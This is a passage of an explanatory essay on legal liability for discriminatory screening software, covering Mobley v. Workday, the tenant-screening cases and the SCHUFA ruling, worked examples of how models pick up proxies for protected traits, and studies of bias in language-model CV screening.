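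Workday relied on an appeals ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents. Lin answered that the ruling protected employees who had limited resources and were already under their employer's tight control, and that neither was true of Workday. But she rejected Mobley's separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because an agency finds workers for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself.

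Without a limit, the agent theory would cover the maker of every program in an office. Lin gave the example of an employer who sorts people by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, and neither is the company whose email service delivers the rejections, because their programs take no part in deciding whom to hire. If iTutorGroup had used someone else's software to build the birth-date filter that the EEOC alleged, the software's maker would not have been its agent either.

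At the hearing Lin had also asked about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, where Mobley graduated. The employers who use the tool don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. So if the law did not reach the vendor, it could deliberately keep Black graduates out of jobs at hundreds of companies and nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Those employers could still face a disparate-impact claim, but Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination.

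In all of this, Lin assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as a judge must on a motion to dismiss. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that the EEOC had supported Mobley. The agency had cited guidance on algorithms that it later deleted. Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday itself discriminated on purpose, which a later section covers.

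### Who belongs in the group

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can join by opting in. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and whom Workday "denied employment recommendations". This means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that the employer either received this result or never saw the application because Workday had rejected it automatically.

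One of the features at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares a job posting with an application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Employers can turn it on or off. Lin therefore excluded from the lawsuit anyone whom an employer had screened only by its own criteria, even if the employer used Workday to do so, as in the spreadsheet example. She left the parties to work out whether a "fair" or "good" rating counts as a refusal to recommend.

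Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period and that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin rejected this objection, writing that if the group was that large, it was because Mobley had plausibly accused Workday of discriminating against a great many applicants. The preliminary certification only lets the lawyers notify possible members, and Workday may later ask the court to break up the group based on the evidence.

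On March 6, 2026, Lin held that the age statute lets job applicants, not only existing employees, sue over disparate impact, as HR Dive reported. She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs amend them. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up the order's effect as "not much, carry on". In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

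The June 22 ruling has more to do with vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that the amended California claims survived because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. This means California law can protect applicants who live in other states. Workday had also argued that, as an agent, it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove a case against each employer before they can hold the vendor liable under California law. Lin also restored the disability claim. She dismissed another plaintiff's new race claim and struck out a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because she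 had not given permission to add either.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and not to certify the wider classes that the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that a court could judge whether it acted as an agent only job by job, because each customer configures the features and the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Lin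 will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anybody.

### How far the two cases conflict

The CoreLogic and Mobley decisions conflict less than their results suggest, most obviously because CoreLogic has gone to trial and Mobley has not. Before the CoreLogic trial, the judge also thought that a reasonable person could find the vendor responsible, but after hearing the evidence, the same judge found that it was not. Mobley's case has not yet reached the stage that Arroyo's case against CoreLogic had reached before that trial.

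The statutes also require different proof. A tenant can sue anyone but has to prove that the defendant made a home unavailable. A job applicant has to show that the vendor is an employer's agent, and the agent then counts as an employer. Lin took part of this idea from a 1982 decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York. The court held that a company running a pension plan was liable as an agent under Title VII because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it. A rejected job applicant in New York may therefore have an argument against a vendor that a rejected rental applicant there does not.

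The most important difference between the products is that CrimSAFE looked up facts the landlord had asked about, while Workday's tools allegedly evaluated people. Under Lin's test, CrimSAFE is rather like a spreadsheet of court records, so she might well have ruled for CoreLogic too. The New York judges also stressed that the landlord had chosen which records were relevant. An employer who turns on a skills score without knowing how it works has made no such choice.

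The courts still disagree on one point, which is how to treat a vendor that supplies its own judgement when the customer makes the final decision. The appeals court rejected Arroyo's argument that it was enough for CoreLogic to make housing "more difficult to obtain". Lin held that applicants over 40 may ask for an order stopping the practice if a biased score made them compete on unequal terms, however much weight each employer gave the score and whether or not they would have got the job. She was deciding only who may sue. If she or a higher court applied the first-step rule as strictly as the New York judges did, a recruiter's click after the ranking might be enough to protect Workday.

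A vendor probably should not escape responsibility for a biased score just because a recruiter made the final decision. In *Staub*, the Supreme Court said that a later decision-maker's use of judgement breaks the link to an earlier, biased report only if it is an independent cause that nobody could have foreseen. The vendor expects recruiters to read applications in the order of their scores. However, *Staub* concerned a prejudiced supervisor, and courts have not settled how well its reasoning applies to a score that nobody intended to be biased.

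### A score from the vendor, a pass mark from the customer

*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a case in federal court in Massachusetts, came between these two. SafeRent is the new name of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, but this case involved a different product, which scored each applicant on factors such as credit history and debts. The landlord set the score needed to pass. Mary Louis, a Black woman, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have paid much of her rent. She alleged that the score ignored the voucher and that this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. When she tried to appeal with evidence that she had paid her rent on time for years, the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

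In a preliminary ruling in July 2023, days after CoreLogic won its trial, the Massachusetts judge refused to dismiss the housing discrimination claims against SafeRent. The parties then settled, and the judge gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent paid about $2.3 million, admitted no wrongdoing, and agreed to stop showing its score for five years in certain cases, including for applicants with vouchers. If it develops a new score for them, an outside body acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it.

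No court decided whether the landlord's control of the pass mark would have protected SafeRent from liability. The reasoning in the CoreLogic decision would help less with SafeRent's score than it did with CrimSAFE, because WinnResidential decided what counted against an applicant under CrimSAFE. A landlord who moves a pass mark from 500 to 450 changes how many people fail but not how applicants rank against each other, and Louis complained about the ranking. If the management company's reply to her was accurate, the company was also close to being a conduit for SafeRent's result.

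European data protection law has gone further. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In Germany, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score but got only a general explanation, because the company treated the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

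The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against SCHUFA in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap like the one that worried Lin. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

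This interpretation of the regulation is authoritative across the EU, although the ruling left the German court to decide whether national law permitted the scoring. A scoring company in this position needs one of the permitted grounds, such as explicit consent or a law that authorises the practice with suitable safeguards. Where the ground is consent or necessity for a contract, people must also be able to get a human to intervene and to contest the decision. The ruling does not make SCHUFA liable for discrimination.

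The European judges considered how much the score determined the outcome, while the New York judges focused on the decisions that followed the product's output. The U.S. Department of Justice had asked how often landlords departed from CrimSAFE's recommendations, which is much closer to the European approach.

### One product in three configurations

Suppose a vendor sells landlords a tenant-screening product with a records filter, a learned score out of 1,000 and a switch for automatic refusals. A Hispanic applicant has a score of 540 and a four-year-old theft charge that a court dismissed. Three landlords use the product differently, and all refuse him.

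The first landlord uses only the filter and leaves the score off. The filter flags every theft charge from the past seven years, and a manager reads the record before refusing the applicant. The second landlord sets a pass mark of 600, and its managers read every file that falls below it. They accept 30 out of every 100 such applicants but refuse this one. The third landlord keeps the vendor's suggested pass mark of 600 and turns on automatic refusals. Every applicant below the mark gets a refusal within minutes, and none of the landlord's staff can see what lowered the scores.

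The table assumes that the applicant can show a disparate impact. It also shows what the vendor's legal position would be if the same product screened job applicants or operated in the EU.

| Configuration | Landlord | Vendor, on the CoreLogic reasoning | Vendor of the same tool for hiring, on Lin's reasoning | Vendor in the EU, after SCHUFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Exposed: it chose to count dismissed charges | Probably safe | Probably safe, like the spreadsheet's maker | Probably outside the ruling, since a manager decides on a record the landlord asked for |
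| Reviewed scores | Exposed for its pass mark and its managers' decisions | Has a fair defence, since managers often disagree with the score | Exposed as an agent that evaluates applicants | Uncertain: managers follow the score 70% of the time |
| Automatic refusals | Exposed, although it cannot explain the refusals | Exposed if a court treats the landlord as a conduit | Exposed, more clearly than with reviewed scores | The score is itself the automated decision |

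The landlord is exposed to liability in every row because it refused the applicant, whether or not it understood why. Buying a score may leave the landlord worse off than writing its own rule, because it has to justify a criterion it cannot describe and may need the vendor's help to do so.

When the software refuses applicants automatically, the vendor would argue that the landlord turned that setting on and could have chosen a different pass mark. The CoreLogic decision partly supports this argument, because the judges counted the landlord's configuration among the choices that separated the vendor from the harm. But the landlord did not judge any applicant by turning on the setting, and it had no policy of its own for the software to apply. The conduit theory should apply here if it can ever apply to software.

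A vendor's knowledge can change who is liable even when the settings stay the same. Suppose the vendor had deliberately built the score to rate people with Hispanic surnames lower and told no customer. Landlords who didn't know would be protected from a disparate treatment claim, but not from a disparate impact claim. If the same thing happened in hiring, Lin's reading of "agent" would make the vendor alone liable for the intentional discrimination. A housing applicant would not need that reading, because the Act covers anyone who makes a home unavailable, but he would still have to get past the first-step rule. A vendor that had secretly chosen the ground for refusing him could hardly argue, as CoreLogic did, that the policy was the landlord's.

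## How a model learns to stand in for a protected trait

The vendor in that last example rated Hispanic applicants lower on purpose. A vendor can also do this by accident, without any record of who is Hispanic. One input may be correlated with the trait, or several inputs together may reveal it. The training target may mean something different for one group than for another, or it may consist of decisions people made with the trait in mind.

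### Where the weight goes when the trait is left out

A postcode, like the refused borrower's school, can reveal race even when the data don't include it. The researchers Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), call this a redundant encoding.

The postcode might predict default because of something that happened in the area, such as a factory closing, or only because it indicates how likely residents are to have the protected trait. Usually both contribute, and for a simple model, one can calculate how much.

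Suppose a lender's records follow this equation:

y = a + βx + γA

Here y is the chance that a borrower defaults. The variable x is 1 if she went to one of a certain set of schools and 0 if she didn't, and A is 1 if she belongs to the protected group. β is the difference the school makes among people of the same group. γ is the difference between the groups among people from the same kind of school. γ may reflect unmeasured things, such as family wealth, so it doesn't have to mean that group membership causes default.

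The lender now deletes A and fits y to x alone. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, gives x a weight of Cov(x, y)/Var(x). Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and variance measures how much one quantity varies. Putting the first equation in place of y gives

Cov(x, y)/Var(x) = [β·Var(x) + γ·Cov(x, A)]/Var(x) = β + γ·Cov(x, A)/Var(x)

The constant a drops out because it never varies. Economists call the last term omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if the trait adds nothing to the prediction once x is known, or if x is uncorrelated with the trait. Yang and Dobbie (2020) point out in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* that this result is mechanical and holds whether or not the equation describes what causes default.

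Take 1,000 applicants from the protected group and 1,000 others. Of the first group 60% went to the listed schools, and of the second 20%. Their default rates follow y = 0.05 + 0.04x + 0.06A, so the school adds 4 percentage points and group membership adds 6. Overall, 40% of applicants went to the listed schools, so Var(x) = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Protected applicants from those schools make up 30% of the total, so Cov(x, A) = 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. The weight on the school is therefore

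0.04 + 0.06 × 0.1/0.24 = 0.065

Three quarters of the applicants from the listed schools belong to the protected group, compared with a third of the other applicants. This difference of about 42 percentage points equals the ratio 0.1/0.24. The model therefore adds about 42% of the 6-point difference between the groups to the school's weight.

The same thing happens in models far more complicated than a straight line. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula. The best prediction from x alone is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by the chance that a person with that x belongs to that group. Of the applicants from the listed schools, 75% belong to the protected group and default 15% of the time, while the other 25% default 9% of the time, so the model gives them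 all 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 9% = 13.5%. The model never calculates the 75% as a separate step, but its scores are the same as if it had.

### Fitting with the trait and predicting without it

Deleting every input that correlates with the trait would remove the proxies but leave the model with almost no inputs. Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight common tools for predicting crime or missed court dates. None used race, but all used records of past crime, which correlate strongly with race. They quote a research director at Philadelphia's probation department: "If you wanted to remove everything correlated with race, you couldn't use anything."

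Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that keeps the correlated inputs. The lender puts the trait A back in the data, and the fit again gives the school its own weight of 0.04. When the lender scores an applicant, it ignores her group and enters the average value of A for everybody, which is 0.5 here. The score becomes 0.05 + 0.04x + 0.06 × 0.5, or 0.08 + 0.04x. In the general formula, the lender has replaced the 75% chance that she belongs to the group with the 50% that applies to everyone.

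| Applicants | Number | Actual default rate | Score with the trait deleted | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group, listed school | 600 | 15% | 13.5% | 12% |
| Protected group, other school | 400 | 11% | 7% | 8% |
| Other group, listed school | 200 | 9% | 13.5% | 12% |
| Other group, other school | 800 | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Average, protected group | 1,000 | 13.4% | 10.9% | 10.4% |
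| Average, other group | 1,000 | 5.8% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Gap between the averages | | 7.6 points | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |

Deleting the trait narrows the gap in average scores from 7.6 points to 2.6, but part of the remaining gap still comes from group membership. The model also disadvantages some people outside the protected group. The 200 other applicants from the listed schools default 9% of the time, but the model estimates their risk at 13.5% because most of their schoolmates belong to the protected group.

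The correction reduces the gap only to 1.6 points (0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016), because the protected applicants went to the listed schools more often and the school predicts default even within each group. Yang and Dobbie use the same method and do not count the remaining gap as unwarranted. That follows from their definition of "unwarranted", which one can reasonably reject. If segregation determined who went to which school, and the worse schools left their pupils with worse job prospects, then the within-group difference of 0.04 is also a product of discrimination.

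The correction makes the lender's score less accurate. Borrowers from the listed schools default 13.5% of the time, but the corrected score predicts 12%. Whether any applicant benefits depends on the cut-off. If the lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it refuses all 800 people from the listed schools under either model. At a cut-off of 12.5%, it still refuses all 800 under the first model but refuses nobody under the corrected one. In a model with more inputs, a smaller weight on the school lets a good income offset it more easily.

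Yang and Dobbie also tried fitting the model to white defendants only and then applying the weights to everyone. They reason that biased policing may have made Black people's records a poor guide to their behavior, so the relationship among white people may be more reliable. However, the court would still enter a Black defendant's own record, inflated or not, into the finished model. In their example of 100 invented defendants, a criminal record adds 70.7 points to the predicted chance of missing a court date if the model leaves out race, 54.1 points under Pope and Sydnor's method and 66.6 points if the model learns from white defendants alone. On data from New York City's pretrial system, Yang and Dobbie found that both Pope and Sydnor's method and the white-only method would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained.

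All of these methods require data on the trait. Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that lenders rarely have data on race and usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. Lindholm and his co-authors built a neural network that needs the trait for only some customers, though they tested it on synthetic data. The law may also bar a lender from using race even to fit a model, and Yang and Dobbie have to argue at length that the Constitution would allow a government to do so.

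### A target that means something different for one group

These calculations assume that the lender should be predicting default. In a well-known case from American health care, the problem was the outcome the model was trained to predict.

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Places were limited and intended for people with complex medical needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that the program predicted each patient's future medical costs and used them as a measure of need. Sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients.

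Suppose two patients have the same severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every few months and costs $9,000 a year. The other can't get the appointments and costs $6,000. If the place goes to the patient with the higher predicted cost, the first patient gets it, even if the model predicts both figures perfectly.

The researchers found that Black patients were sicker than white patients to whom the program gave the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program selected for extra help, and the researchers estimated that this share would have been 46.5% without the bias. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites these figures.

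A vendor running the usual bias check on this program would have found nothing wrong, because it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. Adjusting the weights might not have helped much either, because past bills and doctor visits, if the model uses them as inputs, also understate how ill Black patients are. The better remedy is to have the model predict something other than cost, such as the number of chronic conditions a patient has.

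*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that the researchers said the results might not apply elsewhere. The researchers later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm. The example is still a good one because the bias required no ill will from anyone involved, and the model did exactly what its designers asked.

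### Copying earlier decisions

The target can also be a record of people's decisions. Suppose y in the table is instead the chance that a loan officer refused the applicant, and that prejudice led the officers to refuse members of the protected group 6 points more often than other applicants from the same kind of school. If the lender trains a model on these decisions and leaves out the group, the weight on the school again rises from 0.04 to 0.065. The extra 2.5 points come from the officers' prejudice, and the model applies them to every applicant from those schools.

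The numbers are the same whether the 6 points represent missed payments or prejudice, so telling them apart requires knowing what y recorded. Pope and Sydnor's correction is easier to justify when y is a prejudiced decision, because it then removes the prejudice rather than information that predicts default.

The best-known case in hiring is a CV-ranking model at Amazon, which the press reported in 2018. According to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), the model learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Deleting the applicant's sex from the data would not have prevented this. Even if the word "women's" had also been deleted, the names of women's colleges, sports teams and societies could still have indicated the applicant's sex.

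### Inputs that are harmless one at a time

A lender that checks each input separately can miss a proxy. Suppose that in the protected group, half the applicants own homes in the city and half rent in the suburbs, while among all other applicants, half rent in the city and half own homes in the suburbs. In both groups, half the applicants live in the city and half own their homes. Neither location nor home ownership alone helps predict who belongs to the protected group, but together they identify every member.

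Suppose also that the protected group defaults 11% of the time and the others 5%, and that default rates within each group don't vary with home ownership or location. A scorecard that adds points for owning a home and points for living in the city cannot use the pattern, and a least-squares fit would give both inputs a weight of zero. A decision tree can split applicants first by location and then by home ownership. It would give city owners and suburban renters a score of 11% and everybody else 5%, which reproduces the deleted trait perfectly.

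Real data are never this neat, but milder versions are common. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of the language a person speaks at home, which is a much better predictor of whether she is an immigrant when combined with the country she lives in. More flexible models are generally better at finding such combinations. But Tschantz adds that a simple model may rely on a single input as a rough proxy, while a more flexible model can ignore that input because it has built a better proxy.

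### Names on CVs

A lender can at least list its inputs, but a language model that screens CVs reads the whole document, and anything in it might indicate race or sex. Researchers usually test such models by submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, a method economists developed to test human employers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the largest of the recent comparisons. They made four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 American entry-level job adverts. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They told fourteen language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs for race, and thirteen of the models on twice as many pairs for sex.

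The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. A large field experiment with human recruiters at 108 big American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Of the thirteen later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by between 0.61 and 3.01 points. Two more also favoured Black names, but their gaps were not significant after a correction for testing so many models, and four showed no detectable gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested on sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

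Gao and his co-authors suggest that developers' later training, meant to make models safer and fairer, first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The claimed reversal between generations also depends on a single model from 2023. The newest models they tested date from April 2026, so the study does not cover current ones.

The averages also hide differences that cancel out. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, 3.01 points. It gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. The size of the gap implies that it favoured the candidate with the Black name in roughly 2,180 of those pairs and the one with the white name in 1,460. Some models probably react to any change of name, whatever race it suggests. Even a model with an average gap of zero could reject many people who would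 have got an interview under another name.

Other experiments found larger effects in the same direction as the recent results. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details that a real employer might include, such as a company name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates, in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and in open models. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the model rated women as more qualified and hired them more often, but offered them less pay.

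*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that two earlier studies point partly the other way. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that white names were favored in 85% of comparisons. An and colleagues (2025) had language models score about 360,000 CVs, and the models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Wilson and Caliskan tested retrieval, in which a model ranks CVs by how closely their text matches a job advert, and nobody should expect such a model to behave like a chatbot trained extensively in how to answer people. Gao's comparison of Black and white names pools men and women, so an average close to zero could hide the effect An found. The study on pay shows that one model can favour a group on one question and disadvantage it on another. An employer therefore can't rely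 on a published result for a different model, prompt or task, and has to test the configuration it uses.

The experiments also tested ways of removing the bias. In the Japanese study, telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender did not work, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the difference. Karvonen and Marks likewise found that instructions against bias failed once they had added realistic details. They had more success when they found patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them. The models had evidently inferred both traits from CVs that did not state them.

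Removing names probably works less well outside the laboratory, because researchers design test CVs so that the name carries most of the information about sex or race. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) gives a condition under which withholding a proxy is enough: the proxy must have no causal effect on the remaining inputs. The condition fails if an applicant has gaps in her work history because employers rejected her for years over her name.

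### Deciding what counts as a proxy

So far a proxy has meant an input that gets weight at least partly because it tracks a protected trait. The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz use a similar definition, in which proxy discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking practice is useful at least partly because it disadvantages a protected group. Researchers have proposed many other definitions, and Tschantz sorted them by what they require.

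The simplest definition of a proxy requires only that the input help predict the trait. Tschantz gives the counterexample of a genetic test for sickle-cell anaemia. The gene is more common among Black people, so the result helps predict a patient's race, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to diagnose the disease. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, 2017) also requires that the input affect the model's output, but the genetic test meets that requirement too. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) exempts variables whose use is justified, though someone then has to decide what is justified.

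Other definitions are much narrower. As Sharma describes it, the US Federal Reserve's definition covers an input only if the input predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) looks at the reasons for a single decision. Under its definition, a reason discriminates by proxy if it doesn't mention the trait but applies only to people who have the trait. The definitions give different answers when applied to three of the examples above.

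| Definition | Listed schools | Sickle-cell test | City and home ownership together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps to guess the trait | Yes: guesses based on it are right 70% of the time, against 50% by chance | Yes | Yes, though neither input does so alone |
| Helps to guess the trait and affects the output (Datta) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the decision tree |
| Useful at least partly because it tracks the trait (Prince and Schwarcz) | Yes: 2.5 of its 6.5 points | No | Yes |
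| Predicts only because it tracks the trait (Federal Reserve) | No: 4 points remain | No | Yes |
| Fits only people who share the trait (*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination*) | No: a quarter of these applicants are outside the group | No | Yes |

The school is the hard case, and probably the typical one. Under the Federal Reserve's definition, a lender could keep it in the model without correction because it has some predictive power of its own. That seems too lenient, since even a tiny amount of such power would excuse a very large proxy effect.

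Prince and Schwarcz's definition fits the concern better but is harder to apply. An auditor would normally fit the model with and without the trait and see whether the weight on the school falls, as it does here from 0.065 to 0.04. Tschantz shows that this test can mislead when two inputs predict the outcome equally well, because ridge regression, a common fitting method, splits the weight equally between them. Either one then looks like a proxy for the other, and the auditor needs knowledge of the subject to tell which is the proxy.

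Fagan measures an input's "proxy power" by how much accuracy the model gains from it. An input that adds no accuracy has no proxy power, however closely it tracks sex, and an employer can drop it without losing accuracy. The test is useful for finding a less discriminatory alternative, but it can't distinguish the school's 4 points from its 2.5, because both improve accuracy.

Sharma proposes a test that companies could run on thousands of inputs. For each input, the test finds the value that most strongly indicates membership of a group, because an average across all values can hide it. Suppose 1% of Black applicants list a historically Black fraternity and nobody else does. If half of all applicants are Black, the correlation between listing the fraternity and race is only about 0.07, yet the model can infer the race of every applicant who lists it.

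The test then compares how common that value is inside and outside the group. In the lending example, members of the protected group are three times as likely as other people to have gone to a listed school, so the school scores 3. Sharma uses this ratio because requiring a fixed level of certainty would treat groups unequally. To show with 95% certainty that someone belongs to a group, an input needs a ratio of 19 if the group is half the population but about 614 if it is 3%, so inputs that point to small groups would almost never trigger a warning. When an input fails the test, Sharma would try to adjust it before deleting it. For example, a lender could cap the length of a credit history so that a very long one no longer reveals an applicant's age.

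Sharma lets the company choose the threshold. The listed schools count as a proxy at a threshold of 3 but not at 19, although their effect on applicants is the same. Sharma suggests using inputs that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points, though these also differ between groups. This is practical, but it would make existing practice the standard for judging new models. The test also examines one input at a time, so it would pass both home ownership and living in the city.

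Tschantz doubts that any definition of a proxy can do what regulators might want. Nearly every input is at least a weak proxy for something, so a ban on proxies would either rule out almost all prediction or apply only to an artificially narrow set of cases.

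## When using a proxy counts as intentional or direct discrimination

A court hearing a claim of intentional discrimination has to decide whether someone used an input because of the protected trait. It doesn't need a general definition of a proxy to do this. The leading American case on what "because of" means concerns a state's hiring preference for veterans.

### Knowing about an effect and wanting it

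Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran who passed, regardless of score. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, did well in several exams, but the state ranked her below men with lower scores. On each of the 50 candidate lists in evidence, at least one woman had lost her place to a veteran with a lower score.

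In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Helen Feeney, who had challenged the state's hiring preference for veterans. The majority accepted that the legislators must have known that most veterans were men, so the harm to women was foreseeable. But to prove a discriminatory purpose, Feeney had to show that the legislators had "selected or reaffirmed" the preference at least partly because of its effect on women, and not merely in spite of it. The majority thought the legislators had simply wanted to reward veterans.

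Foreseeability still counts as evidence. When an effect is inevitable, a court may infer that the decision-maker wanted it, although the majority called this inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". The majority added that if no neutral explanation were plausible, the effect alone would show that the rule was really about sex. The veterans' preference had a neutral explanation, and it disadvantaged about 1.9 million men as well as 3 million women. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, would have made the state prove that sex had played no part, because the effect was so lopsided and other states helped veterans in milder ways, such as adding points to their scores.

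The case was about the Constitution, which binds governments, but courts draw the same distinction when they apply discrimination statutes to private companies.

In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension breaks pensions law but is not in itself age discrimination. The Hazen Paper Company had fired Walter Biggins at 62, a few weeks before ten years' service would have secured his pension. The company said he had been doing business with its competitors, but a jury found age discrimination, and the appeal court relied heavily on the pension evidence. The Supreme Court reasoned that age and years of service are "analytically distinct", since a worker of 35 may have been at a company longer than one of 60. *Age Proxy Doctrine*, a 1996 note in the *Cornell Law Review*, explains that the decision rejected the view that acting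 on a factor correlated with age is unlawful age discrimination.

The Court left open the possibility that an employer commits age discrimination by targeting people close to a pension on the assumption that they are likely to be older. Pension status would then be a proxy for age because the employer "may suppose a correlation between the two factors and act accordingly". That description fits a scheming manager but is awkward for a trained model, because the training program finds the correlation and acts on it without anyone supposing it exists.

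### How closely the proxy has to fit

Some criteria track a trait so closely that judges may treat using them as using the trait itself. Their usual example is an employer who rejects people with grey hair. A few of those people will be young, but anyone would understand that the policy was about age.

The example comes from *McWright v. Alexander* (1992), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Debra McWright, who could not have children because of childhood polio, worked for the civil rights office of the U.S. Department of Education. According to her complaint, the office routinely gave biological mothers extended leave. When she was about to adopt, it made her leave conditional on finishing her cases, partly because she could not say in advance when a child would arrive, and then gave her three more cases the next day. An adoptive mother who was able to have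 children would also have been unable to give a date. The Seventh Circuit nevertheless revived McWright's claim, partly because the "fit" between the policy and her disability might be close enough for what it called "constructive" disparate treatment. It did not decide whether her allegations were true.

A looser fit can be enough if there is other evidence of purpose. Newport Beach, California, redefined "household" so that residents had to share one written lease and choose their own housemates. This excluded most group homes for people recovering from addiction, whom housing law protects as disabled. A council member had said an outright ban would risk immediate defeat in court, and he invited the public to judge the city by its results. An official later predicted the city would lose 40% of its group-home beds. The trial judge dismissed this kind of evidence as irrelevant because the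 plaintiffs could not point to similar households that the city had treated better.

In *Pac. Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2013), the appeals court for the western states reversed that ruling without deciding whether the city was liable. It reasoned that a city that wants to harm one group cannot escape liability by harming other people as well. In a footnote, the court explained that using criteria that are "almost exclusively indicators of membership in the disfavored group" amounts to naming the group. It added that a less precise criterion is also unlawful if the defendant adopts it to reach the group and accepts that others will suffer too. The judges thought the two situations differed only in degree.

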